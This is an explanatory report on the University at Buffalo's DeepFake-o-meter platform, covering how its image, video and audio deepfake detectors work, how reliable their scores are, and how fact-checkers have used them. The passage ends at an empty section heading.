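# DeepFake-o-meter: the University at Buffalo's open platform for detecting deepfakes

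## What the platform is and how it handles a file

DeepFake-o-meter is a free website that helps people judge whether AI generated or altered an image, a video or an audio recording. The Media Forensics Lab at the University at Buffalo, part of the State University of New York, runs it under the computer scientist Siwei Lyu. Users create an account, upload a file and choose from a list of detectors, which are programs published by research groups around the world. Each detector returns a likelihood score, a percentage estimate of how likely the file is to be fake, and the lab leaves users to decide for themselves whether it is.

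### Deepfakes and detectors

A deepfake is an image, video or audio recording that AI has generated or altered so that it passes for real. A face swap replaces one person's face with another's. A lip-sync deepfake changes only the speaker's mouth in genuine footage, to match new words. Other deepfakes are entirely synthetic, such as a portrait of someone who never existed. Tuquero, who interviewed Lyu for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reported in *AI-generated audio deepfakes are increasing* (2024) that fake audio typically comes in two kinds. Text-to-speech software turns written words into a voice. Voice conversion makes a recording of one person sound like another, while keeping the emotion and breaths of the original.

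Most of the platform's image detectors were trained on images from two kinds of generator. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One produces images, the other classifies images as generated or real, and the first improves as the second detects its fakes. A diffusion model, the newer design, starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture or video. Both are in everyday use. *Towards Real-World Deepfake Detection* (2025), which gathered fakes from online generation services, found that some services run on GANs and others on diffusion models, while the face-swapping service Reface did not disclose its method. Someone who checks a viral picture will therefore seldom know what kind of generator made it.

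A detector is a classifier, a trained model that sorts files into real and fake. To train one, researchers collect thousands of files and label each as real or fake. The model computes features from a file, such as regularities among neighbouring pixels or the movement of a mouth from frame to frame, and uses them to guess the label. If the guess is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal settings a little. Over many rounds, the model comes to rely on the features that best separate the real examples from the fake ones. The researchers do not have to specify those features in advance, but they do choose the examples, so a detector trained only on face swaps has not learned to detect cloned voices.

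### From research code to a public site

By 2021 researchers had published many deepfake detectors, often with the code, but few people outside the field could run them. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021), who introduced the platform in *DeepFake-o-meter*, blamed the "cumbersome process" of downloading, configuring and installing each program separately. They also wrote that even specialists could not rigorously compare results across papers, because the detectors differed in training data, hardware and architecture.

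Journalists dealt with the first problem by asking an expert. University at Buffalo's *For spotting deepfakes, journalists turn to AI expert Siwei Lyu* (2023) describes one case. A conservative activist with two million followers had shared pictures of Joe Biden and Kamala Harris embracing in the White House, supposedly to celebrate Donald Trump's indictment. Editors at the news agency Agence France-Presse urgently wanted to know whether the pictures were real. Lyu ran them through a series of detectors and pointed out that Harris's hand appeared to have six fingers. He received such requests every week, and University at Buffalo's *DeepFake O'Meter*, a page of its Center for Information Integrity, gives their volume as the reason for building a public tool.

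The first version was much narrower than today's and accepted only video, either as a file of at most 50 MB or as a YouTube link. Users were asked to submit clips showing a single person. They chose among 11 detectors, two of them from top performers in an international detection contest, and entered an email address and a PIN of four to six digits. When the analysis had finished, the lab emailed a download link, and the PIN unlocked a copy of the video with a curve showing each detector's score from frame to frame. In the code that Li and colleagues describe, a lower score meant a more suspicious face, whereas a high likelihood score on the present site points to a fake.

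The platform's public launch is hard to date. In November 2023 the university announced that Lyu and his students would open it "in the coming weeks", and the university has counted submissions from that month. But in March 2024 Lyu told Tuquero that the site had not officially launched, although anyone with an account could already use it for free.

Version 2.0 dates from the same spring. *DeepFake-O-Meter v2.0* (Hou, Ju and colleagues, 2024) listed 17 detectors in April. The June revision, *DeepFake-o-meter v2.0* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2024), added LSDA, which detects face-swap videos. That brought the total to 18: six for images, seven for video and five for audio, though a summary table in the revised paper still lists six for video. The main additions to the 2021 version were image and audio detection. The lab also rebuilt the website so that scores appear on the page.

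On 24 November 2025 the lab added five methods: DIRE, SBI-Image and UIA-ViT for images, LipFD for video, and a second version of RawNet2-Vocoder, an audio detector from Lyu's group. That would bring the total to 23 if the lab had not added or dropped any others since June 2024. As of February 2026, the latest notice on the site's front page, University at Buffalo's *DEEPFAKE-O-METER*, was a 16 January invitation to a one-minute user survey. In October 2026 *Media Intelligence Platform* (2026), a paper about a similar service, still listed version 2.0 among the current platforms that combine several detectors.

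### The path of one file

Version 2.0 of the platform requires an account. Users register with a username, a password and an email address, then confirm the address with a code that the system sends. Ju and colleagues limit regular users to 30 tasks a day and advanced users to 300, while administrators have no limit. A task is one file together with the detectors chosen for it.

The reporter then drags the clip into a box on the homepage. The site accepts mp4, avi and mov files for video, jpg and png for images, and flac, wav and mp3 for audio. (The paper's list for video also includes bmp, tif, nef and raf, which are still-image formats.) The site then displays the detectors that apply to that file type. The reporter can tick one or several, and an icon beside each name links to the research paper and the public code. According to the University at Buffalo press release *UB’s DeepFake-o-Meter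 democratizes deepfake detection* (2024), the site also lists each detector's accuracy, running time and year of development.

Before submitting, the reporter can note where the clip came from and whether it is already known to be real or fake. The site also asks for consent to share the file for academic research. Shared files could help the lab, which trains its own detectors mostly on collections that it or other research teams have put together. Lyu wants the detectors to learn from material that is actually circulating online. Sharing is optional, but the analysis runs on the university's server, so the file goes there even if the reporter refuses. The account's history page also shows a preview of each past submission. This matters for anyone with a confidential recording.

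After submission the clip passes from the website to a separate computation server. A program there watches a folder for new tasks. When one arrives, it reads the username, the file's location and the time of upload, and places the job in a queue. The order of the queue does not depend on arrival alone. Each job has a priority inversely proportional to how often its owner uses the service:

priority ∝ 1 / (the user's query frequency)

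A person who submits two files while another submits twenty therefore gets ten times the priority. This rule stops heavy users from holding up everyone else, such as a reporter with a single urgent clip. The server has eight A5000 graphics processors (GPUs), which run neural networks efficiently. Whenever one is free, the program takes the next job from the queue and starts the detector the user requested.

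Each detector runs in its own container because the detectors were not designed to share a computer. Groups in Naples, Tokyo, Michigan, Hong Kong and elsewhere wrote them in different years, and they need different supporting software, use different data formats and prepare files in different ways. If a detector from 2019 works only with an old release of a software library and one from 2024 only with a new release, installing either release for the whole server breaks one of the two. Virtual machines, an older solution, avoid such conflicts by simulating a complete computer with its own operating system for each program, but they start slowly and waste memory and processing power. A container packages a program with the libraries and settings it needs and isolates it from other programs, while all the containers share the server's operating system. The lab uses Docker, the most common container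 software, and builds a separate Docker image (the template from which a container starts) for each detector. Every detector takes in a media file and returns a probability, sometimes with additional output.

The reporter sees a results page with a progress bar for each chosen detector and an estimate of how long it will take. Scores appear as they come in, without the reporter having to reload the page. A link beside each score opens a fuller report with a description of the method, the reference to its paper, the source code and, for some video detectors, a frame-by-frame analysis. Ju and colleagues caution that a score reflects how closely the file resembles the real or fake examples in that detector's training data, and that nobody should treat it as a definite result.

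On average, a detector took about 30 seconds for an image or audio file and about 90 seconds for a video. Video takes longer because the software usually has to find and crop the face, then examine many frames. The university's 2024 press release promised results "in less than a minute", which holds for images and audio but not for the average video detector. At 90 seconds each, all seven video detectors available in June 2024 would take a minute and a half if seven GPUs were free, and more than ten minutes if they ran one after another.

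### Intended uses, funding and the lab's warning

The lab has intended the platform for three groups since 2021. Members of the public can check a suspicious file. Researchers can run many detectors on the same input, which avoids some of the difficulty of comparing results across papers. For example, the outside study *Benchmarking and Cross-Platform Evaluation of Public Deepfake Detection Models* ran 20 viral clips through DeepFake-o-meter and a second public service, Deepware. Developers can have the lab host detectors they have written. In 2021, they had to divide their code into standard functions that cropped the face, prepared the image, computed a score and converted the score into a label of real or fake. Version 2.0 lets them build and submit their own container.

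Ju and colleagues compared DeepFake-o-meter with 13 other websites that check media and found four that covered images, video and audio. Three of those, DuckDuckGoose, Sensity and Sentinel, were neither open nor free, and the fourth, TrueMedia, required an application for access. Lyu makes the case for his platform by contrasting it with closed services. He argues that a closed service gives one answer from an algorithm it does not name, and that the answer may be right, but the user cannot tell whether it is biased. *Media Intelligence Platform* criticizes systems that combine several detectors for often lacking transparency. This criticism fits the commercial systems better than DeepFake-o-meter, where a user can look up the code behind every score.

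Public money has paid for most of the work. The 2021 paper acknowledges the US National Science Foundation (NSF). The 2024 paper adds the Semantic Forensics programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, as well as the University at Buffalo's research office and its Center for Information Integrity. Lyu's list of grants, on a University at Buffalo page, gives $616,000 for an NSF project on combating synthetic media, $448,000 for the lab's part in the DARPA programme, and $5 million for an NSF project on training people to recognise online deception. Each grant covered a wider programme of research, so these sums are not the website's budget. All three grants are listed as ending by 2025.

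On the front page, the lab describes the hosted methods as "research prototypes" that "may not always produce accurate or consistent results". It asks users to interpret the output cautiously and in context, and accepts no responsibility for misclassifications.

That warning matters more on the website than it did when reporters wrote to Lyu directly, because he and his students also examined every file themselves and sent back a short report with their observations. The detectors could miss signs of a fake. In a fake video of Senator Rand Paul in a red bathrobe at the US Capitol, which went viral in 2023, they caught the spliced steps but missed an oddly curved thumb. The website provides the detectors but no human review, so users who want one have to do it themselves. Lyu said in 2024 that detection needs both algorithms and people. By January 2026, he expected the main defence against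 deepfakes to shift away from human judgement, towards cryptographically signed media and forensic tools such as DeepFake-o-meter (University at Buffalo, 2026).

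## How the detectors work and what they were trained on

Each detector on DeepFake-o-meter measures a particular kind of trace, such as an unusual relation between neighbouring pixels, or teeth that change shape from one frame to the next. Whether it flags a given file depends on that trace and on the fakes its developers trained it on. Ju and colleagues describe both for the 18 detectors available in June 2024, though for the video detectors they name the type of fake each one targets.

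| Detector | What it examines | Training data or target |
|---|---|---|
| **Image** | | |
| Nodown | Fine detail, which most networks lose by shrinking the image early | StyleGAN2 |
| GLFF | The whole image plus selected patches | ProGAN and DALL-E |
| HIFI | The type of forgery and the forged pixels | GAN and diffusion images |
| DMimageDetection | The averaged output of several detectors | ProGAN and latent diffusion |
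| CLIP-ViT | Features from a general vision-language model | ProGAN |
| NPR | Differences between neighbouring pixels | ProGAN |
| **Video** | | |
| DSP-FWA | Warping from fitting a face into the frame | Face swaps |
| FTCN | Changes over time | Face swaps |
| SBI | Traces of blending | Face swaps |
| AltFreezing | Traces within frames and over time | Face swaps |
| LSDA | Features widened with simulated forgeries | Face swaps |
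| Wav2Lip-STA | Patterns within frames and across the video | Lip-sync |
| LIPINC | Inconsistent mouth shapes | Lip-sync |
| **Audio** | | |
| RawNet2 | The raw waveform | ASVspoof 2019 |
| RawNet3 | The raw waveform | ASVspoof 2021 |
| LFCC-LCNN | Frequency features | ASVspoof 2021 |
| RawNet2-Vocoder | Traces of the vocoder | LibriSeVoc |
| Whisper | Features from a speech-recognition model | ASVspoof 2021 |

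Four of the six image detectors were trained wholly or partly on images from ProGAN, a GAN from 2018. Nodown, CLIP-ViT and NPR were trained only on GAN images, so they can detect an image from a diffusion model only if it shares some trace with GAN images.

### Images: NPR and CLIP-ViT

At least one such trace comes from up-sampling, the step in which an image generator enlarges a small grid of numbers on the way to a full-size picture. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking the Up-Sampling Operations in CNN-based Generative Network for Generalizable Deepfake Detection* that GANs and diffusion models both do this, usually by doubling the width and height. In the simplest version, the generator copies each value into a two-by-two block, then passes the enlarged grid through filters that apply the same calculation everywhere. The four values stop being identical, but they remain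 related in a way that neighboring pixels in a photograph are not.

NPR, short for neighbouring pixel relationships, isolates that relation. The program divides the image into blocks of two by two pixels and subtracts the first pixel of each block from all four:

(w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄) → (0, w₂ − w₁, w₃ − w₁, w₄ − w₁)

For example, a block with brightness values of 120, 123, 119 and 126 becomes 0, 3, −1 and 6. This removes most of the picture's content and leaves a map of small local differences, which a compact neural network classifies as real or fake.

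Tan and colleagues trained the network on 18,000 ProGAN images each of cars, cats, chairs and horses, along with an equal number of real photographs. Across 28 generators, it classified 92.2% of images correctly on average. Accuracy fell to 80.1% on their hardest set, which included Midjourney and DALL-E pictures collected from the chat service Discord. The trace therefore carries over from an old GAN to newer generators, but with some loss of accuracy.

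CLIP-ViT came out of *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (Ojha, Li and Lee, 2023), a study of why detectors trained on GAN images fail on images from other generators. In one test, an ordinary detector trained on ProGAN recognised 99.6% of real pictures but only 3% of fakes from a latent diffusion model. The detector had learned a repeating pattern found in GAN images and classified everything without that pattern as real, so the paper calls the real category a "sink class". A low score from such a detector may mean only that the picture did not come from a GAN.

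Their remedy was to use features that nobody had trained for detection. CLIP is a model that learned to match 400 million images with their captions. Ojha and colleagues left it unchanged and used it to convert each picture into a list of 768 numbers. A single added layer multiplies each number by a weight, sums the results into a raw value z, and turns z into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

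Training adjusts only the few hundred weights in that layer, so the detector has little room to specialise in ProGAN's pattern. A second variant stores the lists for known real and fake images and gives a new picture the label of its nearest match. On diffusion and other unfamiliar generators, the version with the added layer was 23 percentage points more accurate than the previous best detector. But when Tan and colleagues retrained the method on their four ProGAN categories, it classified exactly half of their Midjourney test set correctly, which is no better than guessing.

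### Video: SBI and LIPINC

Face-swap software blends the edges of the new face into the frame, which can leave a faint seam, a difference in colour or sharpness, or features slightly out of place. A detector trained on face swaps tends to learn the quirks of the software that made them and to miss swaps from other software. Shiohara and Yamasaki (2022), in *Detecting Deepfakes with Self-Blended Images*, avoided this by training the SBI detector without any deepfakes. They made the fake examples by blending each real face with a slightly altered copy of itself.

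The procedure starts with two copies of one image, a source and a target. The program changes the colour, brightness or sharpness of one of them at random, then resizes the source and shifts it slightly. It locates 81 points on the face, draws a mask around them, and distorts and softens the mask's edge. Finally, it combines source S and target T pixel by pixel, using mask M:

blended image = S × M + T × (1 − M)

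Each pixel comes from the source where M is 1, from the target where M is 0, and from a mixture of the two where M is in between. The result looks like the original photograph but has the seams and mismatches of a face swap. The researchers label it fake and the target copy real. Both show the same person in the same pose, so the classifier has to tell them apart by the traces of blending.

SBI scores a video by cropping the face from each of 32 frames and averaging the results. Shiohara and Yamasaki report AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake above a random real file (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). SBI reached 0.93 on Celeb-DF, a collection of celebrity face swaps, but 0.72 on a collection with many compressed and noisy videos.

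A picture generated from scratch has no pasted face, so it has no seam. In a comparison by Tan and colleagues, the published SBI model correctly classified 93.8% of a face-swap set but only 54.3% of the Midjourney set.

LIPINC, a lip-sync detector from Lyu's own lab, relies on the difficulty of drawing the same mouth consistently. In genuine footage, a person's teeth, tongue and lip colour look much the same whenever the mouth opens to a similar shape. Datta, Jia and Lyu (2024), in *Exposing Lip-syncing Deepfakes from Mouth Inconsistencies*, compare mouths in four steps:

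1. The program finds the face in each frame and crops the mouth.
2. It selects five adjacent frames in which the mouth is open, then three frames from elsewhere in the video with a similar opening and head position.
3. It subtracts each of the eight frames from the next, which gives seven images of changes in the shape of the mouth and teeth.
4. A neural network combines the original frames with these difference images and classifies the video.

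During training, the researchers also measured the similarity between frames and pushed it towards 1 for real videos and 0 for fakes. Most of the useful information came from adjacent frames. Removing the five adjacent frames reduced AUC by 14% on one test collection and 25% on another, while removing the three distant ones reduced it by 4% and 2%.

All the fakes used to train LIPINC came from one program, Wav2Lip. LIPINC scored 0.87 and 0.91 on two lip-sync collections it was not trained on, but its AUC on two sets of face swaps was only 0.60 and 0.67. Datta and colleagues say it cannot handle videos without lip movement or clips too short to supply the distant frames it needs. *Detecting Lip-Syncing Deepfakes* (2025) presents a successor, LIPINC-V2, and a new dataset made with five lip-sync programs, but the platform's November 2025 list of additions does not include LIPINC-V2.

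None of the seven video detectors targets scenes generated entirely by a text-to-video model. A synthetic clip of a flood or an explosion may contain no face, so these detectors would have little to measure.

### Audio: RawNet2-Vocoder

Software that clones a voice usually first produces a mel-spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. A vocoder then converts the chart into an audio waveform. The chart leaves out part of the original sound, so the vocoder has to fill in the missing detail, and each design does this differently. Text-to-speech and voice conversion both end with a vocoder, while an ordinary recording is unlikely to go through one.

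To build training data for *AI-Synthesized Voice Detection Using Neural Vocoder Artifacts*, Sun, Jia and colleagues (2023) took 13,201 clips of real speech from audiobooks, converted each to a mel-spectrogram and rebuilt it with each of six vocoders. The rebuilt clips have the same speaker and words as the originals, so the difference between them is the processing. The dataset, LibriSeVoc, contains about 35 hours of real speech and 209 hours of rebuilt speech.

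The detector reads the raw waveform and learns two tasks at once, telling real clips from rebuilt ones and naming the vocoder. The second task steers it towards vocoder traces. The quantity that training minimises is

total error = λ × (real-or-fake error) + (1 − λ) × (vocoder-naming error)

with λ set to 0.5, so that both tasks count equally.

RawNet2-Vocoder had an equal error rate of 0.13% on LibriSeVoc. This is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses fakes as often as it flags real clips, and guessing would give 50%. On WaveFake, a collection made mostly with other vocoders, the rate rose to 27%, slightly worse than that of the same network without the vocoder-naming task. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the traces their model learns are tied to the vocoders in its training data. A small trial by the Indian technology group Tattle is consistent with this. In the trial,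 described in Shah and Vaidya's slides, *A Look at Open-Source Deepfake Detection*, the detector flagged none of the clips of the politicians Arvind Kejriwal and Narendra Modi as synthetic, although they included a voice clone.

The other four audio detectors were trained on data from ASVspoof, a series of research competitions. Tak, Patino and colleagues write in *End-to-End Anti-Spoofing with RawNet2* that this work was originally meant to protect systems that verify speakers' identities by voice. Fakes made to fool those systems differ from a clip shared on a messaging app with music in the background. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) classes RawNet2 and LCNN as "first-generation approaches" that performed strongly but tended to generalise poorly. In 2024, three of the platform's five audio detectors used one of these two designs.

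### The November 2025 additions

Of the five methods that DeepFake-o-meter announced in November 2025, DIRE does most to fill the gap in diffusion images. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, use a diffusion model to turn a picture into noise and then rebuild it. A picture that came from a diffusion model tends to return almost unchanged, while a photograph comes back with larger errors. A classifier then works on the difference between the original and the rebuilt picture:

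DIRE = | original − rebuilt |

This method requires running a diffusion model for every file. *Low, High, and Semantic-Level Vision-Language Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) criticises such methods because they are slow and depend on the model used for rebuilding, which may not suit images from an unknown generator.

SBI-Image appears to be the blending detector applied to a single picture, which is easy to do because SBI already scores each video frame separately. UIA-ViT also looks for altered faces. *A Timely Survey on Vision Transformer for Deepfake Detection* (2024) says it divides an image into patches and checks whether they are consistent with each other. It estimates which patches are forged, so nobody has to mark them by hand for training.

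LipFD, described in *Lips Are Lying* (Liu, She and colleagues, 2024), detects lip-sync fakes and, unlike LIPINC, uses the soundtrack. It analyzes video frames alongside a chart of the sound, looking for mismatches such as lips that open during silence. It correctly classified 95% of the paper's own test set, but 79% of clips in a test where the fakes came from a lip-sync program called TalkLip. The platform's notice also lists RawNet2-Vocoder-v2 as an audio method but doesn't explain what changed from the first version. Neither LipFD nor any other addition targets fully generated video.

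### What a likelihood score means

A score of 70% means that the file's features fall on the fake side of the line the detector learned, at a certain distance from it. It does not mean that 70 out of 100 such files are fake. Converting that distance into a probability would require testing the detector on many similar files and knowing how common fakes are among them.

The same percentage can also stand for different distances in different detectors. If a detector's raw value z is 0.85, the formula above gives a score of 70%. If another detector computes raw values twice as large for every file, its z is 1.7 and its score is 85%. The two detectors are equally accurate, because they rank all files in the same order and draw the line between real and fake in the same place. Researchers can correct for the difference in scale by calibrating a detector on known examples. Ju and colleagues mention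 such a step only for DMimageDetection, where it uses two real and two synthetic images per model.

The scores also measure different things. An SBI score of 70% could mean that every frame looked mildly suspicious, or that 22 of the 32 frames looked certainly fake and the rest certainly real. In their tests, Shiohara and Yamasaki gave a score of 0.5 to any video in which the software found no face. Under that rule, a score of 50% is not evidence that the video is real or fake. A LIPINC score of 70% is based on eight images of a mouth. A clip with a high SBI score and a low LIPINC score may be a face swap, and averaging the two scores would hide that.

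A high score can also be meaningless when the material is unlike what the detector was trained on. When Liu and colleagues tested the CLIP-ViT method on lip-sync videos, it flagged 99% of the genuine ones as fake.

The direction of the scale also varies between detectors. LIPINC's published design uses 0 for fake and 1 for real, as does the platform's 2021 code, while NPR and CLIP-ViT use the reverse. The current site has to convert their scores to a common direction.

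### The argument over openness

In the University at Buffalo press release, Lyu argues against closed services on grounds of transparency and diversity, since the platform hosts methods from many research groups. Disclosing the training data helps users choose a detector. For example, someone who gets a low score from Nodown can look up that it was trained only on a GAN's output and try DIRE instead.

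However, the detectors are less diverse than their number suggests. Four of the six image detectors were trained at least partly on ProGAN, and four of the five audio detectors were trained on ASVspoof, so several can miss the same fake for the same reason. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts would be. Users also need to know a lot to choose the right detector, such as that a face-swap detector is the wrong choice for a landscape.

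Openness also helps forgers, who can read the same papers and learn which traces to avoid. Liu and colleagues describe an arms race in which the mismatches between lips and sound gradually shrink, and they note that attackers can adapt to remove visible flaws. They do not attribute this to published detection code, and keeping code secret would not stop forgers from testing their work on any service that accepts uploads. Still, once forgers have a reason to defeat a method, it probably loses its value faster if it is public.

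Some of the detectors are hard to run even though their code is public. *A Look at Open-Source Deepfake Detection by reviewing the Deepfake-o-Meter paper* (Shah and Vaidya, 2025) rated ten of the 18 by difficulty. Seven were easy because they came with instructions and a trained model. GLFF was of medium difficulty because users had to train it themselves. DMimageDetection and RawNet2 were hard, a rating for models that need training, have vague or missing training instructions, or both. Only LSDA came with a ready-made recipe for a container. These difficulties support the case for a site that installs the detectors for users, but they also mean that outsiders would struggle to reproduce some of the scores.

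The review also concludes that most of the image and video models detect only changes to faces. That description fits the video detectors but not NPR, which was trained on images of cars, cats, chairs and horses.

It is unclear whether the lab has released the code for the platform itself, which includes the website, the job queue and the containers. Ju and colleagues call the platform open-source, but in the university's press release the term means public access to the algorithms' code, and the front page uses "open-access platform" for the site and "open-source" only for the detection methods. Both platform papers link to the detectors' repositories, but neither links to one for the platform's own software. That software can affect a score by cropping a face differently, loading another version of a trained model or converting the output incorrectly, and a user who reads only the detector's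 code would not see this.

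## What usage records and newsroom cases show

### Who uses the platform

The most detailed usage records cover 115 days, from 8 February to 1 June 2024. Ju and colleagues counted 632 registered users, 445 of whom submitted a total of 4,091 tasks in that period. That is about nine tasks per active user and about 35 a day across the site.

Visits came from 98 countries, with 41% from the United States and 11% from Germany. Google searches brought in 53% of users. The rest followed links from other websites, including news pages such as National Geographic's. The paper does not report how many users were journalists, and two thirds registered with Gmail addresses, which don't show a user's profession.

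Users ran the image and video detectors far more often than the audio ones. Ju and colleagues take this as a sign that suspected fake images and videos are more common than suspected fake audio. Audio may also be harder to submit. Lyu told Tuquero that someone who answers a phone call may not realise the voice is synthetic, or may have no chance to record it, and that there is little to analyse without a digital copy. If so, many cloned-voice phone scams would never reach the site.

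Submissions grew quickly from the start of May 2024, but the growth does not seem to have lasted. In September the University at Buffalo reported more than 6,300 submissions since November 2023. If these were counted in the same way as the paper's tasks were counted, about 2,200 fell outside the 115 days. Even if all of those came after 1 June, the summer rate was only about 22 a day. Both counts are more than two years old, so they are a poor guide to traffic in 2026.

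According to the same press release, users suspected that nearly 90% of the files they uploaded were fake. A high share is expected, since few people check a picture they trust. The university did not report how many of those files turned out to be fake. The lab also cannot determine from the records how often the detectors were right, because it would need independent confirmation of whether each file was real or fake, and the upload form collects only what the user chooses to write about the file.

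### The Biden robocall

Shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary on 23 January 2024, Democratic voters received a phone call in what sounded like Joe Biden's voice. The voice told them that voting in the primary would only help the Republicans and encouraged them to wait until November. The security company Pindrop soon estimated a 99% likelihood that the audio came from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning service. In February Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician, told NBC News that he had made the recording in less than 20 minutes at a cost of $1.

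Tuquero tested the detectors in March, when the answer was already known. She obtained a copy of the call from the New Hampshire attorney general's office and uploaded it to four free tools:

- DeepFake-o-meter returned a likelihood score of 69.7%.
- ElevenLabs' own classifier, which estimates only whether ElevenLabs made a clip, returned 2%.
- AI or Not labelled the voice "likely human".
- PlayHT displayed an error message at every attempt.

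The quality of the copy may explain some of the failures. Pindrop had gotten 84% from the same ElevenLabs classifier, possibly with a different file. Lyu pointed out that compressing an audio file can destroy the traces a detector relies on, and the chief executive of AI or Not blamed noise in the recording.

The university's press release later described DeepFake-o-meter as the most accurate of the four tools. It was the most accurate on this clip, but one clip is not enough to rank them. Tuquero did not report testing a genuine recording of Biden for comparison, and a detector that returned 70% for every file would have done equally well. She also gave a single score for the platform, which listed five audio detectors the following month, so her readers could not tell whether the others would have given similar scores.

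The experts she consulted had little confidence in any such tool. V.S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist at Northwestern University whose group had tested 14 audio detectors, said he could not recommend one. Manjeet Rege of the University of St. Thomas advised combining several detection methods. DeepFake-o-meter makes that easy, but someone still has to interpret the results.

### Deutsche Welle's test of six audio models

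Julia Bayer and Anna Schild, innovation managers at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, tested synthetic audio detectors in August 2025. DW Innovation's *Synthetic Audio Detectors Put to the Test* describes their ten recordings, which were in several languages and included male and female voices. Some were fully synthetic, some mixed real and synthetic speech, and some were genuine, including recordings they had made themselves. They converted everything to MP3 so that each tool received the same format, but the compression may have weakened some traces of synthesis.

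Deepfake Total, a service from the German research institute Fraunhofer, identified seven of the ten correctly, got one wrong and was inconclusive on two. Hiya, a commercial detector, got four right and three wrong and was inconclusive on three.

Bayer and Schild could not produce such a tally for DeepFake-o-meter. By then the platform offered six audio models, developed between 2021 and 2025, and the two ran every file through all six. For most recordings the scores were far apart, sometimes ranging from 0.1% to 99% for the same file. Bayer and Schild did not know how to choose a model or which result to trust.

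One model scored the file well on the real side of its threshold, and another scored it well on the fake side. Differences in scale between detectors cannot explain a gap like this. If the recording was entirely genuine or entirely synthetic, one of the models was wrong.

The published account of the test doesn't give results for each of the six models, so one of them may have matched Deepfake Total's seven out of ten. Ten files are also too few to compare the tools with much confidence. Deutsche Welle disclosed ties to both competitors. Fraunhofer is a long-standing research partner, and Hiya is built into a verification platform that the broadcaster helped develop.

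Lyu leaves the verdict to users and has never promised a single answer. "We do not make strong claims about the uploaded content," he said in the university's press release. One good reason for this is that averaging 0.1% and 99% would hide the disagreement. Bayer and Schild found a similar problem with the other two services, whose overall percentages did not show when only part of a recording was synthetic. Hiya's overall percentage could also contradict its section-by-section graph.

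A range of scores is of little use to a reporter who cannot tell which detector suits the file. The only explanation Bayer and Schild found on the results page repeated the percentage. In 2024, Ju and colleagues planned to evaluate the hosted detectors on real-world data and use the findings to help users choose among them. More than a year later, the Deutsche Welle testers were still asking how to choose. They concluded that the platform was a place to experiment, which is close to how the lab describes it.

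### What fact-checkers cited

Fact-checkers, especially in South Asia, have nevertheless used the platform regularly. The news list on the University at Buffalo's site has six such items between July 2025 and January 2026. Five report that a fake or altered recording was detected, and the sixth is about fact-checking during the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. The list mentions no missed fakes or genuine files wrongly flagged, so it cannot be used to calculate a success rate.

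During that conflict, videos circulated in which Indian prime minister Narendra Modi and two of his ministers apologised to Pakistan and admitted defeat. Chowdhury (2025), in *AI Videos Of PM Modi, Amit Shah & Jaishankar Apologising To Pakistan*, investigated them for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM. He found no credible report of any such statement. The voices were unusually sharp and mechanical, and the lips did not match the words. Hive, a commercial detector, rated the video very likely to be AI-generated. BOOM then extracted the audio and ran it through DeepFake-o-meter, where "most" of the audio models indicated a significant likelihood of AI generation. Chowdhury does not name the models or give their scores. The Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty* (2025) confirms that BOOM used the platform this way, but does not assess the result.

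In October 2025, the site NewsMeter checked a video that appeared to show a local official, Ghulam Mohd, admitting that the home minister had ordered the arrest of the activist Sonam Wangchuk in the Indian region of Ladakh. The official also seemed to urge people to go to the offices of the governing party's workers. Alam (2025), in *Leh ADC admits Amit Shah ordered Sonam Wangchuk's arrest*, found the original press briefing on YouTube, and the official had said neither thing. He took 28 seconds to reach a sentence in the original that came after 20 seconds in the viral clip, and he was looking down at papers at that point in the original but not in the clip.

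Alam also submitted the audio to DeepFake-o-meter. Four detectors flagged it, with scores of 88.1%, 100%, 95.3% and 100%. These results supported his conclusion that the false words came from an AI voice rather than, say, a human impersonator, but the original briefing was enough to show that the viral video was false.

The platform had offered six audio models that August, and Alam reported only the four that flagged the clip. Such omissions matter more in another NewsMeter check, about a video in which the Indian journalist Palki Sharma seemed to accuse India of involvement in the killing of Osman Hadi, a Bangladeshi student leader. The check cites scores from two detectors, 83.6% and 67.3%. If the fact-checkers ran all the available audio models and the rest returned low scores, most of them classified the audio as genuine. The fact-checkers had other grounds for doubt, including unnatural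 lip movements in a few frames and their failure to find the remarks in Sharma's published work. But readers cannot weigh two positive results without knowing how many detectors ran. A newsroom could easily solve this by naming every detector it used and publishing every score.

BOOM named LIPINC as a detector it used to examine a video of a young man, supposedly a Hindu in Bangladesh, appealing for his life. LIPINC returned a score of 100%, and Hive gave a likelihood of 99.6%. LIPINC is designed to detect lip-syncing, whereas BOOM concluded that the video was AI-generated. LIPINC's score may still be sound, since some video generators also have trouble keeping a mouth consistent from frame to frame.

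A similar clip had the same flaw. Clarion India's *Video of Bangladeshi Hindu Appealing for India’s Help is AI-generated* (2026) is a republished fact-check by Agence France-Presse (AFP), probably the one on the platform's news list. AFP noticed that a girl's teeth seemed to fade in and out as her mouth moved. It ran the clip through DeepFake-o-meter, but much stronger evidence came from a reverse image search, which led to a Facebook page with several similar videos. The page's owner told AFP that they were made with AI.

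Fact-checkers have also used the platform on election material. In early 2026 the Bangladeshi research group Dismislab investigated AI-generated "voters" in political videos. According to The Daily Star's *They look like voters. They’re AI*, the group cited DeepFake-o-meter's results alongside SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google embeds in media from some of its AI tools. Unlike a likelihood score, a watermark can link a file to a particular company's software, but only if that software adds one. Neither method can establish whether a claim in a video is true.

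### Fake and genuine videos of Netanyahu

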